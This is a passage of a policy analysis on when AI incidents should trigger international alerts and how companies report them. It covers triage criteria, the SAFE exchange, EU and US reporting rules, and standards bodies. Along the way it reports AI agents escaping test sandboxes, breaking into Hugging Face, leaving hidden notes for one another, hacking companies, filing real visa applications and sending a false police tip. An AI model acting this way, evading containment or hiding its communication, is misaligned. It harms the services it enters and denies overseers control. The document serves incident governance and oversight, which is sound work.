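Deciding whether to send an alert separately from rating the incident's severity is sensible because severity often takes time to establish. Japan's nuclear regulator first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 and did not raise it to level 7 until a month later. Neighbouring countries could not have waited that long for a warning. An AI alert could likewise go out with a provisional severity after a few quick questions, and a firm rating could follow once investigators know more.

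### The eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other fields, and kept eight. An assessor applies them in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response, "alert" means giving other countries information or help, and "discard" means no international action. A shared alert system would send a message in the first two cases.

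1. **Was AI a cause?** The assessor records a confidence level and keeps doubtful cases open while someone looks for more evidence.
2. **Is the AI system in scope?** Some laws exclude military or national security uses, but the framework has no exclusions.
3. **Does the incident call for immediate escalation?** It does if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also does if someone has taken the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of a model with serious potential for misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained. The last condition is that a developer lacks a confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system. None of these requires actual harm.
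4. **Is it part of a pattern?** The assessor combines incidents that share a root cause and occurred close together. The limit is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **How severe is the harm?** The assessor checks whether harm has occurred in any of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy, and rates each one.
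6. **Does the incident's spread require international coordination?**
7. **Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries?**
8. **Was it a near miss that exposed a wider weakness?**

The severity scale for criterion 5 has five levels:

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | Little or no noticeable impact |
| 2 | Minor | Limited impact that is easy to repair |
| 3 | Substantial | Significant impact that requires intervention |
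| 4 | Severe | Serious and possibly lasting impact on people, organisations or systems |
| 5 | Catastrophic | Widespread and possibly irreversible harm, including death, major infrastructure failure or large-scale social disruption |

An incident is escalated if it reaches level 4 or 5 in any category. Ratings from different categories are not added together, so an incident at level 3 in five categories still counts as level 3. The definitions do not make clear whether a single death is enough for level 5.

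Criterion 6, the cross-border test, is a small decision tree:

- If there is confirmed harm in two or more countries, escalate.
- If not, but the harm is still spreading, work out how. It may spread through a shared component, through people reproducing the behaviour elsewhere, or through interactions between AI systems and their users.
- If it can cross a border, escalate when containing it requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible. Otherwise send an alert.
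- If the harm has stopped spreading, go to criterion 7.

The first branch has no minimum severity. Read literally, it would trigger an international response to a chatbot fault that caused trivial losses in two countries. Because popular AI products have users almost everywhere, this branch could let through a large share of all reports. Requiring at least level 3 would be an easy fix.

For criterion 7, the assessor estimates *D*, the irreversible share of the damage, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). The assessor makes separate estimates for four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring society to its earlier state. If the developer has permanently lost control, *D* is 1 for regaining control and for both later stages. The true value is rarely clear at the start, so the first decision is based on the worst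 case that fits the evidence.

Near misses can lead to an alert under criterion 8, but not to escalation. A near miss qualifies only if it could have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries. If the failure could only happen in one company's system, the company or its national authority handles it. This limit is reasonable because people abroad can do little with a warning about a weakness they do not share. But the framework does not specify how to treat an incident that caused minor harm and narrowly avoided something much worse.

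### Ten incidents and their variants

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, then changed some of the facts to see whether the outcome would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason | Effect of changing the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity level 4 | Similar attacks using other companies' models would strengthen the case |
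| Grok users made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 countries | No change needed |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss | Escalate if thieves had used the access tokens |
| Chatbots allegedly contributed to delusions and suicides | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders | A rise among children would strengthen the case |
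| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Hazard that could grow | Probably escalate if many agents did the same |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement | Escalate at once if AI had helped make the poison |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion | No change |
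| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause | Full assessment if the chatbot had encouraged the attacker |
| Russian military intelligence ran a campaign of AI-made fake news | Escalate | Combined severity of level 4 or 5 | Still escalate |
| A linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity level 4 or 5 | Still escalate |

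The variants mostly changed the outcome in the expected direction, which is encouraging. But the researchers who wrote the criteria also chose the cases and judged the answers. All ten incidents were unusual enough to attract attention, so the exercise doesn't show how many routine reports would meet the criteria.

Several results are also hard to reconcile with the written rules. The military case dropped out because of an exclusion, although Criterion 2 excludes no domain. The ricin case should arguably have stayed open, since nobody knew whether AI had played a part. The assessment of the agent that attacked a programmer assumes that the developer could still intervene, although nobody had identified the operator or the model. Moltbook exposed about 35,000 email addresses, presumably belonging to people in several countries, but did not count as causing cross-border harm.

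These are fixable problems in a new proposal, but they suggest that two assessors could easily disagree. Gomez and colleagues accept this and recommend exercises in which governments, developers and members of the public apply the criteria to real cases.

### Why rules miss serious incidents

The comparison with existing AI rules revealed four design patterns that cause serious incidents to go undetected. One is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. By the time harm is obvious, it may be too late to contain.

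Rules that assess each incident separately also miss harm that builds up across many incidents. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and a regulator looking at one image would not have seen the scale of the problem. Grouping incidents helps, but companies would have to share data to find patterns across their products. Even then, a deadline can pass before investigators connect related incidents. They connected parts of the Russian campaign months or years after the events, using intelligence and journalism that no AI company had in its logs.

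Legal definitions can be too hard to apply in an emergency. For example, an on-call engineer cannot settle overnight whether an incident meets the fundamental-rights part of the AI Act's definition. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on measurable criteria to use instead. These criteria would sometimes give the wrong legal answer, but an error matters less for an alert than for a fine because a regulator can correct it later.

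The fourth pattern is treating every problem as a single event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This kind of harm has no clear beginning or end, so a cross-border alert would either stay active permanently or never be triggered. The proposed solution is to set a baseline and respond to unusual increases, as banks do with fraud.

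A sudden rise in incidents after a model update seems to warrant an alert because it gives recipients something to investigate, whereas a stable rate belongs in regular reports. But a company that sets its own baseline has an incentive to set it high. Common definitions would help, but they will take years. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, therefore favour starting with imperfect working definitions and improving them through use.

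### Applying the criteria to the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents had broken into its systems but not whose they were. An assessor working that day might have answered as follows:

| Criterion | Likely answer on 16 July | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Yes, with high confidence | Little |
| 2. Scope | Yes | None |
| 3. Immediate escalation | **Unclear** | Whether the unknown developer could stop its agents |
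| 4. Pattern | No known pattern | Whether earlier escapes at OpenAI had the same cause |
| 5. Severity | Level 3 | Level 4, because so many developers depend on Hugging Face |
| 6. Cross-border spread | **Unclear** | Where the harm occurred and whether the agents were still active |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Some, since nobody can undo the copying of private code | Whether this affected other countries |
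| 8. Near miss | Probably yes | How close the agents came to causing worse harm |

Criterion 3 matters most, and its wording leaves room for argument. The framework's summary describes an AI system that has "evaded the control of its frontier developer", which fits the breach well. In the full version, the criterion is met if the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene. OpenAI could later have argued that it had been able to shut down the test all along, even though it did not know it needed to. But nobody could confirm that ability on 16 July, so it was safer to treat the criterion as met.

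The answer to criterion 4 depends on who assesses it. Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI's agents had escaped before. Someone at OpenAI who did know would still have had to choose which time limit to apply. The hijacking of Hugging Face accounts in May falls outside the 30-day limit for a shared technical cause but within the 90-day limit for a common behaviour, such as breaking out of test environments. OpenAI has found no evidence linking those accounts to the breach, so the incidents may not count as a pattern even under the 90-day limit.

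Criterion 6 requires yes-or-no answers to questions that nobody could answer at the time. Extending the worst-case rule from criterion 7 to the whole framework would help. The assessor would record an unknown as a provisional yes until someone found evidence against it.

An assessor more cautious about escalating would probably still have decided on an alert under criterion 8. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, but changes to a popular model could have reached users in many countries. Most of the disagreements are therefore about the size of the response, and other countries would have been warned either way. A version of Annex 2 for AI might have led to an alert faster, because the attack was unusual and could plausibly have spread abroad, so the answer to two of its questions would have been yes.

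### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when serious incidents are rare. Suppose a hypothetical system receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 20 warrant an international alert. A filter that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly passes 1% of the rest would produce 18 correct alerts and about 100 false alarms.

| | Warrant an alert | Do not warrant an alert |
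|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 20 | 9,980 |
| Passed by the filter | 18 | About 100 |
| Stopped by the filter | 2 | About 9,880 |

The system sends about 118 alerts, of which 18 (15%) are justified. Catching all 20 serious incidents would raise this share only to about 17%. Reducing the rate at which non-serious reports are wrongly passed from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 64%, because false alarms would fall from about 100 to about ten.

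Annex 2 has a far higher error rate in the best test of it. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) covers 175 past disease events. An investigator applied the four questions using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events the experts judged to be of international concern, but also 80 of the other 129. At these error rates, the imaginary system would send about 19 justified alerts and nearly 6,200 false ones.

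WHO can tolerate this because it receives few notifications. By December 2011, more than four years after the rules took effect, its secure website listed 24 events reported by the United States, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Officials also use their judgment to dismiss obvious non-emergencies, whereas the investigator in the test applied the questions strictly. An AI incident-alert system would probably receive many more reports, some written by software, and could not rely on low volume.

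In the test, early answers about international spread matched the experts' later view 81% of the time, compared with 58% for whether an event was unusual and 50% for whether it was serious. An AI trigger should therefore probably give more weight to signs of spread than to first impressions of severity, though software may spread less predictably than disease.

Tiered alerts make mistakes less harmful. In the invented example, duty staff in each country could receive all 118 alerts as ordinary notices, a little over two a week. Reviewers would then mark some as urgent, which would trigger a phone call. If they upgraded 90% of the justified alerts and 10% of the false ones, there would be about 16 justified calls and ten false ones a year. The two justified alerts that reviewers did not upgrade would still arrive as notices, whereas a stricter filter would have removed them.

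Reviewing takes time, so an incident that meets criterion 3 should be treated as urgent from the start. Two tiers, urgent alerts and ordinary notices, are probably enough for AI, because more tiers would mean more arguments about which one applies. According to Gomez and colleagues, humanitarian agencies ranked crises at three levels until 2018, when they replaced the levels with a single decision on whether to scale up their response.

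These tiers should not depend on whether the law requires a report. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts, recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. That may be a good way to divide legal duties, but a voluntary report about an agent that almost escaped could be more urgent than a mandatory report about harm that has already stopped.

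### Who should decide

The organization reporting an incident can decide fastest whether it warrants an international alert. Hugging Face, for example, had enough information on 16 July to warn others without waiting for an official to agree. A company responding to an attack also knows more about it than anyone else.

However, reporters have their own interests. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it causes harm, but also have the least reason to report it. In the school shooting case, OpenAI had closed the user's account for violent activity but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for contacting police. Victims have less reason to stay silent but may exaggerate or blame the wrong company.

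A national authority can compare accounts from several companies, and other governments may take its warnings more seriously. The International Health Regulations work this way, with an office in each country that notifies WHO. These offices' experience also shows how approval causes delay. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports that 40% of the 133 offices surveyed needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying WHO. About 31% worried that contacting neighbouring countries early might alarm those countries' governments unnecessarily.

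In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 5% of respondents said they had decided not to send a notification about a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true share may be higher, since this is awkward to admit.

Informal contact before a formal notification can reduce the delay. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, officials need approval from the health department to notify WHO of a listed disease, but they may discuss a strongly suspected case before laboratory tests confirm it. An AI authority could also discuss a strongly suspected incident before confirming it. It would still have to work out whether it was the right authority, which is difficult because the victim, the developer and the servers may be in different countries.

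The host would receive reports from many countries, so it could apply one threshold to all of them and notice when separate incidents had a common cause. But it would depend on others for its facts and could seriously damage a company by getting them wrong. Governments might also tell it less if it could publish a warning over their objections.

Dividing the decision would avoid the worst of these problems. Any registered reporter could send an ordinary notice without permission. The national authority could add information or ask for an urgent alert, but could not block the notice. The host would decide within a few hours whether to make the notice urgent, assuming the worst about anything still unknown, and could downgrade the alert later.

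Other countries should also be able to report an incident. The Health Regulations ask governments to tell WHO, where practicable, about risks they find outside their own territory, which makes it harder for a government to conceal an outbreak. A similar rule for AI would let the owner of an affected service, or its government, report an incident before the developer did. It would also let companies accuse competitors, so the host should require evidence for any notice that names someone other than its sender.

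## Getting organisations to report

A threshold for international alerts is useful only if the people who know about an incident report it. AI companies usually know first, but reporting can drive away customers and expose them to lawsuits and investigations. Aviation has reduced a similar problem since the 1970s by protecting people who admit mistakes, and in August 2026 an industry alliance proposed an exchange for AI on roughly that model. The European Union and several American states instead require some reports.

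Companies and officials mostly agree that reporting matters. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security, and better sharing of information and incidents came second for importance. But a company that ranks reporting highly may still not report that its own model broke into somebody's servers, because admitting it could do the company serious harm.

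### How pilots report their mistakes

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and close calls, including their own.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a mistake he made while flying. A controller told him to stay out of the controlled airspace around a busy airport, but another radio call drowned out part of the message, and he thought he had permission to enter. He flew through a corner of the airspace and nothing happened. He reported it anyway, because the same confusion could end worse for someone else.

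The report goes to NASA, which cannot punish pilots and has no commercial interest in them. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and send it back without keeping a copy. They delete the names of people and companies from the report, and remove or generalise dates and times that could identify someone.

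In return, under its *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, the FAA waives certain disciplinary action against people who report a potentially unsafe incident within 10 days. The stamped strip proves that the report was on time. The FAA may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it does not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The waiver covers only unintentional violations. It does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names still attached.

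NASA publishes the anonymous reports in a database and selected lessons in a bulletin called CALLBACK, both open to everyone. The reports are a good record of how mistakes happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody knows what share of pilots file one.

A pilot can file a safety report without asking the airline. A comparable system for AI might have been useful in late May 2026, when one team at OpenAI saw the notes that agents were leaving each other in the package service. An engineer on that team could have described the notes anonymously, and other laboratories could have searched their own package services for something similar.

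Removing names would protect AI engineers less than it protects pilots. Many thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a single detail, such as the software in a test environment, might identify the company. Analysts would have to remove more from each report, and some reports would no longer be much use.

### What SAFE would require

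On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation opened a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for public comment. People from Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat, Cisco and CrowdStrike wrote it with other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance promotes open AI models and tools for cyber defence. At the time it was about a week old and had more than 120 member organisations. In September the alliance's website (*AI security has to be built in the open*) still listed SAFE as the current request for comments, so the rules and deadlines described here are proposals.

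Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* summarises the draft. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- gets into or exploits someone else's system without permission;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would keep the evidence, including the prompts, a record of what the agent did, the tools it used and the credentials and permissions it had. An operator who believed the target was only a simulation would still have to report the incident. Otherwise, a company could escape the duty by designing its test badly.

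Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, adds a separate deadline for telling customers, which makes five in all:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
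| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

SAFE rightly has the people at risk hear before the exchange does, but it would be too slow to serve as an alert system by itself. The July breach was over before one full business day had passed. The "as soon as possible" deadline matters most to victims and is also the easiest to stretch. OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents on 20 July, and eight days later it was still promising to notify the owners of other affected services.

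SAFE would analyse the confidential reports for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. Where appropriate, it could also publish tests, detection rules and guidance on incident response. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", able to follow the work but not direct it. If observers are allowed to read the confidential reports, companies will worry about regulators seeing what they disclose. Otherwise, a government might learn of a serious incident only from the public report, up to a month later.

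The Linux Foundation and Nvidia both present NASA's system as the model. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the software that surrounds an AI agent and can record its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. However, investigators use flight recorders after accidents, which the FAA's waiver does not cover. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. SAFE would use the same confidential process for an agent that nearly escaped and one that broke into another company. Confidentiality suits the near escape, but outsiders who have been harmed have a stronger claim to a public investigation.

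### Objections to the proposal

The companies with the most to report may never join the alliance. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members when it published the draft, and Cawley (2026) noted in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that Google was missing too. Hugging Face could have reported the July breach as a victim, but OpenAI would have had no duty to report what it knew.

Accascina's main objection is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because its participants would be organisations with a commercial stake in AI and no international public institution has a role in it. The Linux Foundation answers that SAFE would have independent governance and that no single vendor or part of the industry would control its findings. This addresses the fear that Nvidia might run the exchange for its own benefit, but governments and users outside the industry would still have no say in which events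 count as incidents. Accascina proposes that bodies such as the OECD and the ITU help to write the categories and spread the lessons from the start. He points to the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, which began under private leadership in 1998 and needed almost 20 years to settle its international legitimacy. He accepts that industry builds faster, and he does not want an intergovernmental body with a veto.

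Accascina also worries that only members will learn the lessons. People build AI systems wherever they can get a model and enough computing power, so non-members could keep repeating mistakes that members already understand. He wants reports to stay confidential but lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions that expire. The company whose system failed could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe. The draft allows publication "where appropriate", so the dispute is mostly about the default. Accascina's version seems better, because "where appropriate" could easily become a reason to withhold embarrassing lessons.

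SAFE also offers nothing like a pilot's limited immunity. Julien Soriano, a senior security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that the draft had met very little pushback and that people wanted to share. This is weak evidence, since no one had yet had to report a serious failure. Hoefer (2026) explains the risk in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know.

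Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escaped agents. GovAI recommends small trials of "safe harbour" arrangements that reward early and frank reports. Another difficulty is that immunity is valuable only to someone who expects a penalty. The FAA can ground a pilot, but Fischer and Presta note that the main American law against hacking requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. The companies probably worry more about private lawsuits, which a regulator cannot waive.

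Lawmakers might encourage organisations to report by stopping courts and regulators from using a prompt first report as an admission of fault. Courts and regulators could still establish the same facts from logs and witnesses, and a company that reported late would lose the protection. Victims would give up very little, and engineers could write down their first guesses without a lawyer checking each one.

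Flores's other objection, and the hardest to answer, is that outsiders usually cannot see what happens inside an AI company, whereas air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where there is none now. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone find out what a company has left out. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

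Outsiders sometimes see part of an AI incident. Hugging Face found the July intrusion in its own systems, and Flores cites a case in which a cloud provider's firewall caught an escaped agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. SAFE would admit cloud companies, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. They could provide some independent evidence, as radar does for air traffic controllers. GovAI would go further and require developers to preserve specified data, make their agents easier to trace back to them, and accept independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.

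### What the law requires

The table compares the main legal duties, along with the EU's voluntary code.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights | Regulator in the country where it happened | Start date was August 2026, but see below |
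| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU general-purpose AI code | As Article 55, for companies that signed | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As Article 55 | Yes, but voluntary |
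| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in the urgent cases | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | Office in the state's financial regulator | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities | From January 2027 |

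Article 73 covers AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for these high-risk systems, in some cases to 2028, and Article 73 is of little use without them. Even with those rules in force, Article 73 would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's test agents were not a high-risk product on the European market.

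The deadlines get most of the attention, but the triggers matter more. California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm;
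- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this.

The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, so it was not the first or third kind, and it did far too little damage to be the second. The fourth comes closest, but agents that take a route nobody has blocked are not necessarily deceiving anyone. According to GovAI, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold. By the end of November, no breakout had clearly met it. New York and Illinois will get their reports sooner than California, but they use essentially the same definition, so they might not have heard about the breach either.

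OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether it had to. As Fischer and Presta explain, the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably leaves the breach out. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Silence would have protected OpenAI very little, because the breach was already public, but a cynical lawyer might still conclude that reporting it caused more trouble than keeping quiet would have. Regulators who want early reports should expect the first one to be incomplete. Article 73 allows for this by letting a full report follow later, and the same should apply to general-purpose models.

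Under European law, even a perfect report would not have spread the lessons of the breach. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent external investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with other developers. The AI Office may therefore know a good deal about an escape while engineers at another laboratory repeat the mistake that led to it.

One alternative is to drop the requirement of harm. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have each developer write a "national security case" before deploying a system, setting out claims about why it is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of the claims would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. If OpenAI had claimed that its sandboxes kept agents off the internet, it would have had to report the events of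 late May about six weeks before the breach. But OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in July, so a rule tied to deployment might not have covered it. GovAI would avoid this gap by explicitly including models in training, testing and internal use.

### Washington's disclosure process

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has escaped. The White House began building a process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real one. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

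The White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Within days it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. It is unclear how binding these requirements are without a law behind them. Companies that want government contracts or fear new regulation may comply anyway, but foreign developers have less reason to.

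On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for advanced AI. Under the last three practices, which concern reporting, developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They can send information about incidents and near misses to all three agencies.

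The most useful part is the definition of a "control incident", which occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight set by its operator. It counts whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An event falls outside the definition if an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, because the attack is then the primary cause. The July breach was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, since the first is defined by its source (an AI system) and the second by its target (a computer system or its information).

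This trigger would have applied much earlier than California's. The package-service takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July fits the definition well, even though it harmed no outsider. With a 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A report alone would not have stopped them. But under the practices, developers should also verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work, and OpenAI had restarted its tests on 7 July.

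The agencies have not defined control incidents consistently. In a statement four days later, the NSA described them as significant actions outside the user's intent "with real-world impacts". A company relying on this wording could leave out an escape that affected nothing outside its own network, which the practices would include. The agencies have also left a scale for scoring severity to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, lists sharing incident information as an area for future work, so the details may yet improve.

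Companies have to notice an incident before they can report it. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard in early October, so detection accounted for most of the delay. In every regime in the table, the time allowed for reporting starts when the company learns of the incident, or later, so a company that checks its logs less carefully gets more time. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

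The practices partly address this by recommending that companies look for hidden communication between agents, keep humans involved in testing their controls, and work with independent auditors. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Critics object that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a few small research groups, including METR, instead of established security firms. Using both would be better, because security firms know intrusions well but mostly have less experience of why a model would attempt one.

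The agencies also recommend that each company open a channel for outsiders to report incidents to it. If every major laboratory had had one in July, Hugging Face could have asked them all on the same day whether the agents were theirs.

### One report for several authorities

A company whose AI agent acts across borders may soon have to report an incident to the EU, the US federal government, two or three American states, the affected organisations and perhaps SAFE. Reporting duties can multiply, as they have in cybersecurity. The think tank R Street (2022) tried to chart every existing and proposed federal rule on reporting cyber incidents and data breaches, and the chart's list of abbreviations includes regulators of banks, nuclear plants, transport and the stock market. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, expected a law on cyber incidents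 at critical infrastructure to move forward soon, with important details still uncertain. That law requires the attacked organisation to report, while AI laws mostly require the developer to do so, so both could have to report the same event.

The differing deadlines are less of an obstacle than they look. Suppose that all these rules had applied to the July breach, and that the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face's credentials:

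| Regime | First report due |
|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Immediately |
| New York and Illinois | 23 July |
| SAFE | 24 July |
| EU code, as a cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| California | 4 August |

A short report on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public, would have met every deadline except perhaps the first. By then the company could name the main victim and the developer, even if it did not know the full extent of the damage. Each authority could then have asked for whatever else its law required.

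One standard report could therefore meet several authorities' content requirements if they all accepted the common record that ISO and the OECD are working on and added their own questions in an annex. California's law already allows something similar. The state's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer that follows it also complies with the state's rules. The federal practices might eventually qualify, though they would probably need a firm deadline first. The EU has no comparable arrangement with American authorities.

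Somebody also has to deliver the report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standard reports about AI flaws to everyone affected. The proposed centre is meant for independent researchers, but a similar one could forward a company's incident report to each authority the company named.

Confidentiality is harder to standardise than content. California exempts these incident reports from its public records law, but a copy held by another government may have no such protection. A company that expects one recipient to publish its report will leave the candid details out of every copy. The shared part should therefore contain only facts that the company could accept being made public. Technical evidence and early theories about the cause should go in annexes for named recipients.

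A common form also wouldn't oblige anyone to fill it in. In July 2026 OpenAI could have sent the same form to California and the EU, but California would still have had no right to demand it. Aligning the conditions that trigger a report would require new legislation. The federal definition of a control incident is a reasonable starting point, because engineers can apply it without first assessing how much harm an agent has done.

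## How an open specification becomes an international standard

Companies and governments are more likely to share one report form or alert protocol if a recognised international body has approved it, even if another organisation wrote it. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), the format for disaster warnings, began in an industry consortium and became an ITU standard within two years. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security logs, was due to become one in June 2026 but is still a draft.

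### Who proposes and who votes

An industry that wants an ISO standard takes its idea to its country's ISO member (ANSI in the United States), which contacts ISO, according to ANSI's *Developing Standards within ISO*. National members vote on whether to start the project, a working group of experts writes a draft, and the responsible committee comments on it. Every national member then has 12 weeks to vote. Under ISO's long-standing rule, a draft passes if two-thirds of the countries taking part in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 40 countries voted, 30 of them committee members, the draft would need at least 20 of those 30 in favour and no more than ten negative votes overall, so one hostile government could not block it alone.

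Under rules in force since 5 October 2026, ISO also automatically cancels any project that has not reached approval within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year (ISO, 2026). ISO/IEC 25870, the planned standard for AI incident records, should meet this deadline if it keeps to its target of October 2027.

A finished specification can skip most of the drafting. The Linux Foundation's OpenChain project used an earlier version of this shortcut to turn its specification for open-source software security into ISO/IEC 18974. Under the rules in ISO/IEC (2026), the current version is open to committees, organisations that already work with them, and outside bodies recognised as submitters.

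ITU-T, the ITU's standards arm, calls its standards Recommendations and has two ways of approving them. The faster one suits purely technical texts. Once a study group, or committee, agrees that a draft is ready, governments and member companies have about four weeks to comment. If they raise problems, experts revise the text and another review of about three weeks may follow, according to ITU's *About AAP*. Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process* gives ten weeks as the minimum from start to finish. A revised Recommendation on cyber defence centres took three months in the winter of 2025–26.

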